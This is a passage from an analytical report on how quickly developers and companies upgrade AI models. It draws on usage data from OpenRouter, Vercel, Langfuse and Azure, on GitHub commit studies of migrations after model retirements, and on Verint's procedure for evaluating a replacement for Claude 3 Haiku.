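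Fradkin presented this research at a workshop on the economics of AI. The organisers wrote in MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* that they were surprised users so often stayed with older models on a platform where switching is so easy. They suggested that testing a new model may cost more than it appears to.

### Turnover on a growing platform

In December 2025, OpenRouter's ten most used models handled about 60% of its tokens. The same ten had handled about 20% in August and 30% in September. None of them had come out yet in February, so all ten were less than ten months old in December.

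This is good evidence about the age of the models in use, but weaker evidence about how many integrators upgraded. Demirer and colleagues chose the ten models for their popularity in December, so a steep rise from zero was to be expected. OpenRouter's traffic was also growing very fast, from around 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to over 250 billion in April, by Fradkin's count. If every customer of an old model had stayed and sent as many tokens as before, the model would still have lost about four-fifths of its share in those three months.

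The newest models in heavy use were also not the most capable available. Demirer and colleagues matched the traffic with benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 at the end of the year. By then the best model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models at about 0.6 or lower. The economists conclude in the later journal article, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, that firms are using price cuts to upgrade to more capable models. Some firms surely are, but new customers who started on better models would also have raised the median.

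### Programming and legal work against trivia and marketing

OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests by subject, such as programming, legal questions or translation. The sample is about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who have agreed to it, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Demirer and colleagues used these categories to find the leading model for each subject over successive 30-day periods.

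In programming, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, each time right after the new version's release. Legal work also moved quickly to new versions. In trivia and marketing, a Gemini model led, but by December 2025 users had not yet moved to its latest version, Gemini 2.5.

A low budget doesn't by itself keep a product on an old version. Users doing legal work moved quickly between cheap models, paying an average of $0.16 per million tokens of input, slightly less than translators and about a ninth of what people paid for search engine optimisation. Programming better fits the explanation that fast movers need the best model and will pay for it. It had the highest average benchmark score of any category (0.51), while trivia had one of the lowest (0.37).

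Which model leads a category is a rough measure of how fast traffic moves. A small shift can change the leader when two versions have similar shares, while a larger shift may not if one is far ahead. In a category with few customers, one big application may determine the leader. Translation traffic is about as concentrated as a market with two unequal competitors. The categories are therefore better for ranking kinds of work by speed than for estimating how many days each took to switch models.

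### Established companies on Azure

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Demirer and colleagues plotted the share of firms that used each of the two most popular models on Azure at the time, relative to its level in launch week. Both shares had been fairly flat before the launch, and afterwards the economists saw "an immediate and steep decline". Azure's customers probably include more established businesses than OpenRouter's, so this is the closest evidence on how such companies upgrade. Because the scale is relative, it shows how sharply use of the two models fell, but not what percentage of all Azure firms switched.

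A count of firms lags behind the actual shift in usage, because a firm that moved nearly everything to GPT-4o but kept one old application running still counts as a user of the old model. New customers who started on GPT-4o, however, lowered the older models' shares without anyone switching. They probably account for part of the decline, but a steep fall right after launch would require an extraordinary number of new customers in a short time.

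Automatic upgrades are also unlikely to explain the shift, because under Microsoft's current notice rules they would show up only some weeks after a launch. Most of the firms that left the older models probably chose to switch.

GPT-4o was a large improvement on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Firms may switch more slowly when the improvement is smaller, as from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The speed of switching also differs considerably between industries, firm sizes and models, according to the abstract of a talk on the same research in Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis name only OpenRouter as their data source in the abstract of the journal version, so the Azure result appears to rest on the 2025 working paper.

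In the Azure records, about a quarter of firms used more than one model in a given month in mid-2023, and about half did by mid-2025. But in June 2025, most of the firms using several models sent over 90% of their traffic to one of them, and Demirer and colleagues interpret the small remainder as experiments. A substantial minority sent at least 15% of their traffic to a second model.

If they are right, the date a firm first sends requests to a new version is a poor measure of its upgrade lag. A firm may send a new model a handful of requests on the day it comes out but keep its customers on the old one for months. The date the firm switches its main model would be a better measure.

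Surveys of companies are less useful here because they mostly ask about changes of provider. Willison (2024) quotes a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures on why organisations move to a new model. Security and safety came first at 46%, just ahead of price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). The answers suggest that a publicly reported flaw could speed up a move, but they don't distinguish between upgrading from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 and switching between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) doesn't show how quickly companies upgrade either. It reports that 52% of Ramp's customers that pay for Anthropic or OpenAI pay for both, but a company that can easily switch between the two may still run an outdated version of each.

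### Claude versions on Vercel in 2026

Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* covers more recent releases. Vercel hosts web applications and runs a gateway to AI models. The index uses seven months of gateway traffic, up to April 2026, from more than 200,000 teams.

According to Vercel, teams split their Claude Sonnet traffic among Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 in October 2025. In January 2026 most of it went to 4.5, and in April most went to 4.6, with very little left for earlier versions. Vercel reports that Sonnet 4.6 had most of the Sonnet traffic by its first full month. Traffic to the more expensive Opus models shifted similarly, with Opus 4.1 leading in October, 4.5 in January and 4.6 in April, when Opus 4.7 already had about a quarter of Opus traffic.

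The older versions remained available on the gateway throughout, so teams were not switching at the last minute before a shutdown. Vercel's conclusion that the AI companies "no longer set the upgrade timeline" for their models is fair for the teams that moved early, but too strong in general, because teams that stay on an old version still have to move by its retirement date.

Vercel's figures suggest that the speed varies. Sonnet 4.5's snapshot name is dated 29 September 2025, so October was its first full month, and it still shared the traffic with two older versions then. Sonnet 4.6 seems to have taken over faster. The chart shows only three months, too few to tell whether Sonnet 4.5 took five weeks or three months to gain a majority.

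Vercel profits from easy switching between models, so it has an interest in describing switching as common. Its figures also give great weight to the heaviest users. In April 2026, requests in which the model called a tool, such as a database or another program, made up 22% of all requests but 59% of tokens. A programming agent that reads thousands of lines of code counts for much more than a shop's chatbot, though more people may see the chatbot's answers.

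The large customers are also unusually well equipped to switch. Teams that send over ten million requests a month regularly use 35 models on average, while teams that send between 1,000 and 10,000 use three. A company that uses 35 models almost certainly has routing software and tests that let it replace one without much trouble. Most teams on the same gateway could therefore take much longer to switch than the token-weighted figure of several weeks.

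### One week at Augment Code

The move to Sonnet 4.5 reversed in one product. Augment Code, whose programming assistant lets users choose among models, published daily shares of requests for the week after the release.

| Date in 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| 2 October | 56% | 34% | 11% |
| 4 October | 57% | 32% | 12% |
| 6 October | 52% | 37% | 10% |

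Two-thirds of requests went to Sonnet 4.5 one day after the date in its name. That many programmers probably didn't each decide to upgrade overnight. Augment Code may have made the new model the default, although it doesn't mention this, and some users then went back to the model they knew.

Augment Code argues instead that developers were matching models to tasks, using Sonnet 4.5 for long, complicated changes and Sonnet 4 for routine edits. Both explanations fit the numbers, and one week of data isn't enough to tell which is right or where the shares settled. Most of the decline came in the first three days, which looks more like developers ending a trial than slowly discovering each model's strengths. On Vercel, which has different customers, Sonnet 4.5 did take most of the family's traffic by January.

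Augment Code's data also show a problem with measuring upgrades in tokens. Sonnet 4.5 produced about 7,500 output tokens per user message, and Sonnet 4 about 5,500. If users had sent the same number of messages to each, Sonnet 4.5 would have produced 58% of the two models' output tokens. A new version that writes more can therefore gain share of tokens without gaining users, which may have inflated the shares of some new models on OpenRouter and Vercel.

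### Older models at the top of Langfuse's ranking

Langfuse sells software that records what an application sends to a model and what comes back, so developers can find faults. Its customers access models in many ways, and OpenAI's models dominate. *State of LLMs on the Application Layer* (Krauth, 2025) uses records from over 20,000 organisations to rank models by share of use.

In September 2025, the most used model was GPT-4o mini with 14.2%, followed by GPT-4o with 10.9%. Both lines were more than a year old. GPT-5, released on 7 August, had 1.7% in its first full month. The table groups Krauth's figures by type of model and shows the newest version's share of each group, calculated from those figures.

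| Type of model | Newest version | Older versions | Newest version's part of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-5: 1.7% | GPT-4o: 10.9%; GPT-4.1: 9.8% | 8% |
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-5 mini: 3.2% | GPT-4o mini: 14.2%; GPT-4.1 mini: 8.3% | 12% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-5 nano: 3.4% | GPT-4.1 nano: 1.0% | 77% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 9.4% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.7% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4: 3.6% | Sonnet 3.7: 1.5%; Sonnet 3.5: 0.6% | 63% |

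The table leaves out Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of the month, and any model outside Krauth's top 15. The last column is therefore slightly too high where older versions still had a little traffic.

GPT-5 had taken very little traffic from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by then. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, had most of its family's traffic on Vercel after a similar time. Part of the difference may come from the customers, since Langfuse's figures cover many kinds of applications and Vercel's give great weight to large teams and agents. Part may also come from the models. GPT-5 nano did much better than GPT-5 mini even though OpenAI released them together, perhaps because it attracted new uses.

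Krauth does not say whether the shares count requests, tokens or something else, so they can't be compared precisely with Vercel's figures. The ranking also has only one entry for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in several snapshots, so it doesn't show upgrades from one snapshot to the next.

Krauth concludes from the same data that models have an effective life of about six months, because several models from the top 20 of October 2024 had almost vanished a year later. His ranking is hard to reconcile with six months as a general rule. GPT-4o mini had declined from an average of 24.2% over the twelve months to 14.2% in September, but it was still first 14 months after the date in its snapshot's name. The six-month figure may describe models that lose their place quickly, but a popular, cheap model can last much longer.

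Similar figures come from Poe, an app in which people choose among chatbots from many companies. VentureBeat's *AI power rankings upended* reported that, in data up to May 2025, GPT-4o had 35.8% of Poe's text messages and the GPT-4.1 models had 9.4% within weeks of their launch. That is fast uptake for new models, but GPT-4o still received nearly four times as many messages. These figures reflect choices by individual users, who can switch models easily, rather than by integrators.

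### How long early users stay

Aubakirova and colleagues at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz had records of individual requests, which outside researchers lack. Their dataset covers over 100 trillion tokens, and most of the analysis concerns the year to November 2025. They could see the time, model and length of each request, but not its text.

The study found that use of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, jumped when a strong new model such as DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 came out. New families often reached large-scale use within weeks. The increases lasted beyond the first few weeks, which the study interprets as a sign that developers were putting the models into real products and not just trying them.

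They also measured retention by grouping users according to when they first used a model and checking how many in each group still used it in later months. For some models, an early group stayed far longer than later groups. The researchers compare this to Cinderella's slipper. In their account, the new model solved a problem for these users that no earlier model could, so they had little reason to look further.

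Tunguz (2026), an investor who cites the study on his blog, puts the share of users who remain in the fifth month between high single digits and about 40%, with the most loyal early groups near the top of that range. The roughly 60% or more who had left by then include any users who gave up on a project or switched to another company's model, so that share is an upper limit on how many moved to a successor.

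This kind of retention matters for exposure because the early users, who adopted the model when the public knew least about its flaws, are also the most likely to be using it months later. An integrator can adopt one version quickly and the next slowly, which can combine the risks of fast and slow adoption. A single average for upgrade lag would hide such cases.

### Old and new versions side by side

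Open-weight models also show how upgrading happens without forced retirement, since many companies can host the same model and its creator can't switch it off everywhere. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of requests from the last quarter of 2025 that passed through AI Ping, a service that measures and routes traffic to such hosts.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which the study counts together, received 32.0% of the requests among 16 model families. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 came next with about 25%. Developers also kept using Qwen2.5-72B after Alibaba released several Qwen3 models, and kept using QwQ-32B alongside the newer Qwen3-32B. These shares count requests rather than tokens, so longer answers from the newer models don't distort them.

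Li and colleagues write that their figures are consistent with integrators being slow to leave models they know, but that a snapshot of old and new versions in use together cannot prove it. The customers of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 may have tested V3.2 and decided against it, or they may use each version for different tasks. Some may be new customers who picked the older models because they were widely available (23 of the 29 hosts in the sample offered them).

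Li and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that could support the stronger claim. The first is a series of usage figures starting at each release date, as in the Claude charts of Demirer and colleagues. The second is a curve showing where each group of customers goes after leaving a model. The third is a survival analysis, which starts with everyone using the old version when its successor appeared and estimates, week by week, how likely those who remain are to leave. The last two need records of the same integrators over time, including those that never move.

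## Code repositories: when applications leave a retired model

A code repository holds a software project's files and their history. Every saved change, called a commit, has a date and usually a short message from the developer, so anyone can look up the day a public project left a particular model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected commits that moved projects off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have retired. By Kim's main estimate, 82% of the moves came after the old model's shutdown date. In the traffic data, by contrast, heavy users moved within days or weeks of a new release.

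### From 22,555 commits to an estimate of 82%

Kim searched GitHub with 22 queries that combined the names of retired models and services with words such as "deprecated", "migrate" and "shutdown". The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and left out forks, which are copies of other projects. It returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 repositories.

Many of these commits only mentioned a retired model in passing. Kim therefore compiled a table of 46 retirements from the three providers' pages and kept a commit only if its message named one of those models and contained a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Kim also dropped commits that moved a project to the named model, as when a developer replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash. That left 5,139 commits. In 3,933 of them the model had already shut down, so Kim could compare the commit date with the shutdown date. The other 1,206 concerned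 models that still worked, such as those OpenAI was due to shut down on 23 October 2026.

Two graduate researchers in Kim's group then read 300 of the matched commits, 50 from before the shutdown and 50 from after it for each provider. They worked separately and agreed closely on which commits were migrations, but they accepted only 62% as such. The rest were updates to model lists or documentation, moves to the retired model that the filter had missed, and commits that mentioned the name for other reasons.

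False matches were more common among commits made before shutdown, so correcting for them raises the share of migrations that came after it. Depending on the provider, 24% to 80% of the early commits were genuine, compared with 48% to 86% of the late ones. In the raw data, 72% of commits came after shutdown, so 1,000 commits would include 720 late and 280 early ones. If 75% of the late commits and 43% of the early ones were genuine (invented rates within Kim's ranges), there would be 540 late and 120 early migrations, a late share of 82%. Kim's own correction, which used separate rates for each provider, also gave 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for any bias in what the search found.

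The median migration came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the late migrations, 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

### Late migrations and broken applications

The coders classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. For most late migrations, these labels don't support the description in Kim's abstract, which says they came after the application "had started failing". If 82% of migrations were late and 40% of those were repairs, about a third of all migrations were documented late repairs. The true share is probably higher, because some developers who fixed a broken product will not have mentioned it. But even if every "planned" change was a repair, the share would be only about 70%.

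A late commit can have a harmless explanation. The application may not have been in use, or the old model may have been a menu option that nobody chose. A developer may also have switched the live product to a new model before the shutdown and cleaned up the code afterwards.

Some products did break. In the week after each of three Claude shutdowns (3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku and Opus 4.1), developers made 25 times as many of these commits as in an average week of the preceding two months. This jump is hard to explain except by errors that began on the shutdown date. Many of the commit messages describe the failure. One developer complained that "every outreach draft 404'd" (404 is the error code for something a server cannot find).

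In 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), the application's own error handling had hidden the failure by showing an apology, an empty result or a demonstration mode. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. After Gemini 2.0 Flash shut down, another project's analysis feature failed for weeks before anyone noticed. Changing the model name wasn't always enough to restore service, because some newer models reject settings that the old one accepted, such as `max_tokens`, a limit on the length of the answer. About 7.5% of the commit messages mention changes to such settings.

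The weeks after a model's retirement count as an outage, not as exposure to its flaws, because the model no longer produces output. Most of these projects still named the old model in their code on its last day, so if they were in use, their users were exposed to its flaws until the provider retired it.

Kim's sample also leaves out developers who changed models without naming the old one in the commit message, and those who abandoned their projects. The first omission probably makes the late share too high, since someone repairing a failure has more reason to write "model retired" than someone making a routine update. Several of Kim's search terms, including the error code `model_not_found`, also favour repairs. Leaving out abandoned projects has the opposite effect, because those applications never moved to a new model. Nobody knows how large either group is, so the 82% figure is best applied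 only to migrations whose commit messages name the old model.

### Does longer notice help?

After correction, 89% of the migrations away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The figures for OpenAI and Google are much less certain, with intervals of 59% to 73% and 52% to 78%. Anthropic also gave the shortest notice of the three, and Kim calls notice length the policy lever "most clearly associated" with whether applications break.

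The table gives Kim's raw shares for each retirement with at least 20 commits. It covers commits from a year before the shutdown to 180 days after.

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Commits | Made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
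| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL·E 2 and 3 | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | At least 365, date not firm | 1,053 | 47% |

Kim used logistic regression to model how the odds of a late migration change with the length of notice. Kim's coefficients imply that doubling the notice cuts those odds by 61% to 65%. For example, if 90% of migrations were late (odds of nine to one), doubling the notice would lower that to about 78% (3.5 to one).

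The number of commits makes this result look more certain than it is. All commits about one retirement share the same notice period, so a thousand commits about three models provide only three notice periods to compare. Kim accounted for similarity among commits from the same repository, but not among commits about the same retirement.

Kim also compared whole retirements, which avoids the problem, and found a much weaker link. The rank correlation between notice and late share was −0.53 over 13 events. A value of −1 means the late share always falls as notice increases, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship. If there were no real link, a correlation that strong would turn up about 6% of the time (p = 0.06).

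Much of the correlation between notice period and late migration depends on the Assistants API. Among the 11 other retirements in the table with a stated notice period, the rank correlation is only about −0.3. The GPT-4 vision preview had six months' notice, and 97% of migrations from it were late, about the same share as for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had two months' notice.

The retirement of the Assistants API also differs from the others because the API was a service for building assistants, not a model. To leave it, developers had to rewrite code instead of changing a model name. Kim suggests that the extra work may have encouraged them to plan ahead.

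Its late share of 14% is also likely to rise. OpenAI shut the service down on 26 August 2026 and Kim's search ended in September, so late migrations had only about a month to appear. If they arrive at the average pace in Kim's data, with 27% of them in the first month, the share would eventually reach about 38%. That would still be the lowest in the table, but far less of an outlier. The same problem affects Claude Sonnet 4, which had been retired for little more than three months. Kim reads its 79% as a sign that developers react faster when a current model retires, but some slow migrations hadn't happened yet.

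Notice length is also hard to separate from the provider. Every Anthropic retirement in the table had 114 days' notice or less, and every OpenAI retirement had 179 or more. Excluding the Assistants API, 78% of the OpenAI commits came after shutdown, compared with 86% of the Anthropic commits. That difference could come from the notice length or from the kinds of projects that use each company's models. Among Anthropic's six retirements, the ones with longer notice had more late migrations (a rank correlation of about +0.6), though four of the six notice periods are within two days of each other.

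A firm year of notice probably helps, but Kim's data can't show whether six months is much better than two. The January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be a better test because OpenAI gave only about half its usual notice. If notice length matters as much as Kim estimates, the share of applications that leave late should be clearly higher than in OpenAI's earlier retirements.

Google's retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash is a partial test of how developers respond when a shutdown date isn't firm. Google first published an earliest possible date, then set the shutdown for 31 March 2026 and, in early March, postponed it to 1 June. From February to July, developers moved away at a nearly constant 23 to 29 commits a week, with no rush before either date and no wave of repairs afterwards. Kim suggests that developers may not rush to meet a date that can move, but can't rule out that Google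 switched the model off gradually. The steady rate may also be partly an artefact of Kim's sampling, which kept only the first 200 to 300 results of each search window and would flatten any peak. Kim names Gemini 2.0 Flash as the retirement most likely to be affected.

### A small change that few projects prepare for

Leaving an old model usually takes little code. The median migration changed two files, adding 14 lines and deleting six. Applications that only send prompts to a model added six lines, those that let the model use tools added 63, and those that first look up documents for it added 155. The 62 projects with fine-tuned models added a median of 693 lines, because the new base model made the old training useless. The late share was 58% to 74% in all of these groups, so developers with more work to do did not start much sooner.

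In 94% of the migrations, the developer edited source code, and Kim concludes that the model name was "hard-coded" there. In the other 6%, only settings or documentation changed. Developers changed the name in three or more files in 26% of all migrations.

The 94% is probably too high for applications in general. Many companies keep the model name in an environment variable or a hosting service's control panel. Changing it there leaves no commit, so Kim's data doesn't include the best-prepared projects.

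In 3% of the migrations, the project already routed requests through an abstraction layer, code that lets a program switch between models. These migrations were late about as often as the rest (70% against 72%). The median migration with a layer changed four files and added 20 lines, while the median without one changed two files and added eight lines. These figures do not support Kim's claim that a layer makes the change smaller. Migrations in which a developer built a new layer were the largest, with medians of six files changed and 164 lines added.

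The late share was between 80% and 82% at every level of popularity, measured by GitHub stars, even after Kim removed model catalogues and similar tools.

Few developers switched providers when they migrated. Of the 2,236 migrations whose messages name the new model, 8% went to another company's model, and a further 16% kept the first provider and added a second. Kim reports that 7% of developers switched providers, whether or not they mentioned a failure. Those who moved before the shutdown switched more often (13%) than those who moved after it (7%), perhaps because a planned move leaves more time to compare alternatives.

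Most projects moved to a successor from the same company, though not always a recent one. Developers who left Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically went to Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5, skipping several versions. Those who left the GPT-4 Turbo preview, which OpenAI shut down on 26 March 2026, typically chose GPT-4o. OpenAI will drop GPT-4o from its API less than ten months after that shutdown, so these developers will have to migrate again.

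Going through one retirement doesn't seem to make a project more likely to migrate on time at the next. Kim found 85 repositories that had been through at least two retirements, and the share of migrations that were late was 73% at both the first retirement and later ones. With so few projects, the real change could be anything from a 13-point fall to a 13-point rise. The median migration came 22 days after the shutdown in later retirements, compared with 45 days in the first. Developers may have learned to repair faster, or the slowest migrations from the more recent retirements may not have happened yet.

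### How often code names an alias

A developer who uses an alias can get a new version without making a commit, so the change does not appear in a study like Kim's. Two studies by a Montreal research group give an idea of how common this is. The researchers looked for "code smells", coding habits that tend to cause trouble later but are not outright bugs. One is leaving the model version unpinned, as in `gpt-4o`.

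*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, December 2025) reported unpinned model names in 72 of 200 open-source Python projects (36%). The researchers checked 23 of the detector's warnings by hand and found 22 correct. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, May 2026) reported unpinned names in 381 of 692 projects (55%), using an extended detector. They were the most common of the nine faults it checked for and accounted for more than half of all warnings. On files labelled by hand, 87% of the detector's warnings about unpinned names were correct, and it found 86% of the real cases.

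Both the detector and the selection of projects changed between the two studies, so the rise from 36% to 55% doesn't mean that pinning became less common in those five months. The first study's own search required more than 20 stars on GitHub, while the second accepted three. Both also included the same 100 projects from an earlier collection. The make-up of the larger sample isn't entirely clear, because the parts that Chenail-Larcher and colleagues describe add up to 592 projects, 100 fewer than their total.

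The 55% is also a poor estimate of how many products change versions automatically. A project counts if it has even one unpinned call, which could be in a test or an example. Some of the names belong to models that developers run on their own computers. The detector reads one file at a time and can miss a version set elsewhere in the project. It also uses only the model's name, so it may misclassify Anthropic's newer, undated snapshots.

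Most of OpenAI's aliases are retired with their model generation, so a project can change versions automatically for two years and still appear in Kim's data when its developer has to replace the name. Pinning isn't the main cause of late migration. Both coders blamed a pinned snapshot in only 6 of 118 genuine migrations, although they agreed less on this question than on the others.

### Software libraries and the missing deadline

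Developers were slow to update the software they depended on long before language models. Most programs use libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that someone else maintains. *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (Kula, German and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 4,600 GitHub projects and found that 81.5% still used outdated libraries. The similarity to Kim's 82% is a coincidence, since Kim's figure counts migrations after a deadline. Of the developers contacted because their projects contained a library with a known security hole, 69% said they hadn't known about it, and these developers then updated promptly. Others put off updates because updating meant extra work and responsibility.

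Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2017), in *On the reaction to deprecation of clients*, followed 25,357 projects that used five popular Java libraries. The share that had ever updated ranged from 8% for one library to 74% for another. Among those that did, the median delay after a new version's release ranged from 63 to 909 days. Staying on an old version caused few immediate problems, because a deprecated function is "still functional" in the version the project already has.

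A retired model stops working for everyone on the same day, so developers can't put off replacing it indefinitely. Thousands of projects can run an old library for years without any sign of trouble, but when projects neglect to replace a model, the neglect becomes visible as a wave of repairs after the shutdown.

Both kinds of study suggest that many developers are late because they don't know they need to change their code, not because they have decided to wait. For three of the Java libraries, the median project that reacted to a deprecation did so on the day it became visible. Sawant and colleagues looked at 20 such cases and found that the developers had just upgraded the library, seen the warning and fixed the code at once. Retirement emails may go to a contractor who once set up the account, and several developers in Kim's data learned of a retirement from an error message. Kim proposes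 putting a warning in API responses and automatically checking the model names in a project's code against the providers' retirement lists.

### Months in repositories and weeks in traffic

Demirer and colleagues found that much of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic on OpenRouter moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet within days of the new model's release on 24 February 2025. But in Kim's data, 91% of the commits that moved a project away from Claude 3.5 Sonnet came after its shutdown on 28 October, at least 246 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release.

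The main reason is that the two methods start counting at different times. Kim excluded any commit made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement. Anthropic gave 76 days' notice for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the earliest eligible commit dates from mid-July, about 140 days after the release of 3.7. The data therefore omit every developer who upgraded in the spring. The sample contains only projects that still used the old model as its retirement approached, including the slowest to upgrade.

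This can make a very large difference. Suppose 1,000 applications use a model when its successor comes out, and 900 of them switch in the first two months. Of the 100 that remain, 18 move before the shutdown and 82 after it. Kim's method would cover only those 100 and correctly show that 82% of them migrated late. Yet only 8.2% of all 1,000 applications would have migrated late, and the median application would have switched within two months.

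Commit counts and traffic figures also use different units. A commit counts once whether it changes a student's weekend project or a product with a million users. Traffic figures give the most weight to the heaviest users, who Vercel's data suggest also tend to be the best equipped to switch.

The two kinds of evidence therefore describe different parts of the same market, and neither shows how many applications upgrade early and how many stay until the end. A survival analysis of the kind Li and colleagues describe could show this. Public repositories contain the dates needed for that analysis, at least for projects that keep the model name in their code. However, Kim's search began with the migrations, so it could not count the projects that had already left or never moved.

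## Tests of old against new versions: why integrators wait

The median migration in Kim's data changed only two files. But a small edit can change how the whole product behaves, so an integrator has good reason to compare the old and new versions before switching. Only 4.5% of commit messages in the data mention an evaluation or regression tests, which check that what worked before still works.

### What an integrator checks

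Many products pass the model's answer to another program, which expects a fixed format such as XML or JSON. If the new version leaves out a label or adds an opening sentence, the program may be unable to read the answer. The integrator also needs to check accuracy on its own cases, because a public benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a model answers questions about, for example, one bank's refund rules.

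A new version may decline questions that the old one answered, or guess where the old one responded "I don't know." If the model uses tools, it also has to pick the right tool and fill in the right values, such as an account number where the tool expects one.

Integrators also need to check whether the new version rejects any of their settings, a problem that complicated some of the migrations in Kim's data. Mahmoudi and colleagues advise developers to set the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, instead of relying on a default. But *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't accept a temperature setting, so code that follows this advice can fail after an upgrade.

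Response time and cost depend partly on how many tokens the new version generates. In Xu and Wu's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% more tokens per request than GPT-5.5 on tasks with detailed instructions, while GPT-5.5 used about half as many as GPT-5.4 on hard mathematics. An integrator's bill can therefore rise or fall even if the price per token stays the same.

### Verint's replacement for Claude 3 Haiku

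Verint sells customer service software. It has over a dozen products that use language models, and it has had to replace models about once a year. One of its systems uses a company's documents to answer questions, mainly for staff who are dealing with customers, and handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint chose a new model for this system as Claude 3 Haiku approached retirement.

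The procedure has six steps:

1. List the models that meet the company's requirements on privacy, bias, licensing, cost and regional availability.
2. Drop any that can't keep to the required output format.
3. Run the rest on test questions, counting correct answers and "I don't know" replies.
4. Drop any that are slower than the old model, less accurate or much more likely to reply "I don't know".
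5. Check the style of the answers and, if necessary, improve the prompt and test again.
6. Choose one or more models that together cover every region and type of input, then compare price and quality.

Grading the answers by hand would take too long, so Verint used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, as a judge. Three people graded 146 answers to measure how often the judge was wrong. Casey and colleagues later dropped one of the three question sets, which included 25 of those answers, because it contained too few wrong answers to be useful. On Verint's own questions, they estimated that the judge passed about 90% of the right answers but also 38% of the wrong ones.

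Casey and colleagues account for these errors when they compare models. They assume that an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the judge sees it. An answer that passes then has a 71% chance of being right (0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.375)), and one that fails has a 13% chance. They repeat the calculation with many plausible error rates to get a range for the difference between two models. Assuming equal odds is too pessimistic when most answers are right, and it tends to make differences between models look smaller.

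The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in correct answers compared with Claude 3 Haiku. HotpotQA is a public set of questions that each require facts from more than one document.

| Candidate | Verint's questions | HotpotQA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 | +8.2 | Passed, but expensive and missing from some regions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 | +7.2 | Too slow |
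| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | +6.4 | Chosen as the main model |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 | +5.6 | Passed, but missing from some regions |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 | +6.8 | Passed, but expensive and missing from some regions |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | +4.8 | Chosen for requests with files |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 | +2.4 | No clear gain |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | +3.4 | No clear gain |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 | −1.3 | Less accurate |
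| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Not compared | Not compared | Could not keep to the XML format |

Six of the eleven candidates were clearly more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku on both sets, so staying on the old model meant accepting lower accuracy, at least once they were available. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the largest gains, but Verint needed a model it could run in every region and chose two from other companies.

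The test was small and only in English. Casey and colleagues say Verint's own question set had 51 questions, but their percentages fit a set of 94. They don't report how many hours or weeks the migration took. Each question set needs human grading only once, since Verint can reuse the grades to calibrate later comparisons.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first well-known study to measure how a model changed while its name stayed the same. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. *ChatLog* (2023) had already begun to record ChatGPT's answers to the same questions every month and every day, and had found mostly small shifts.

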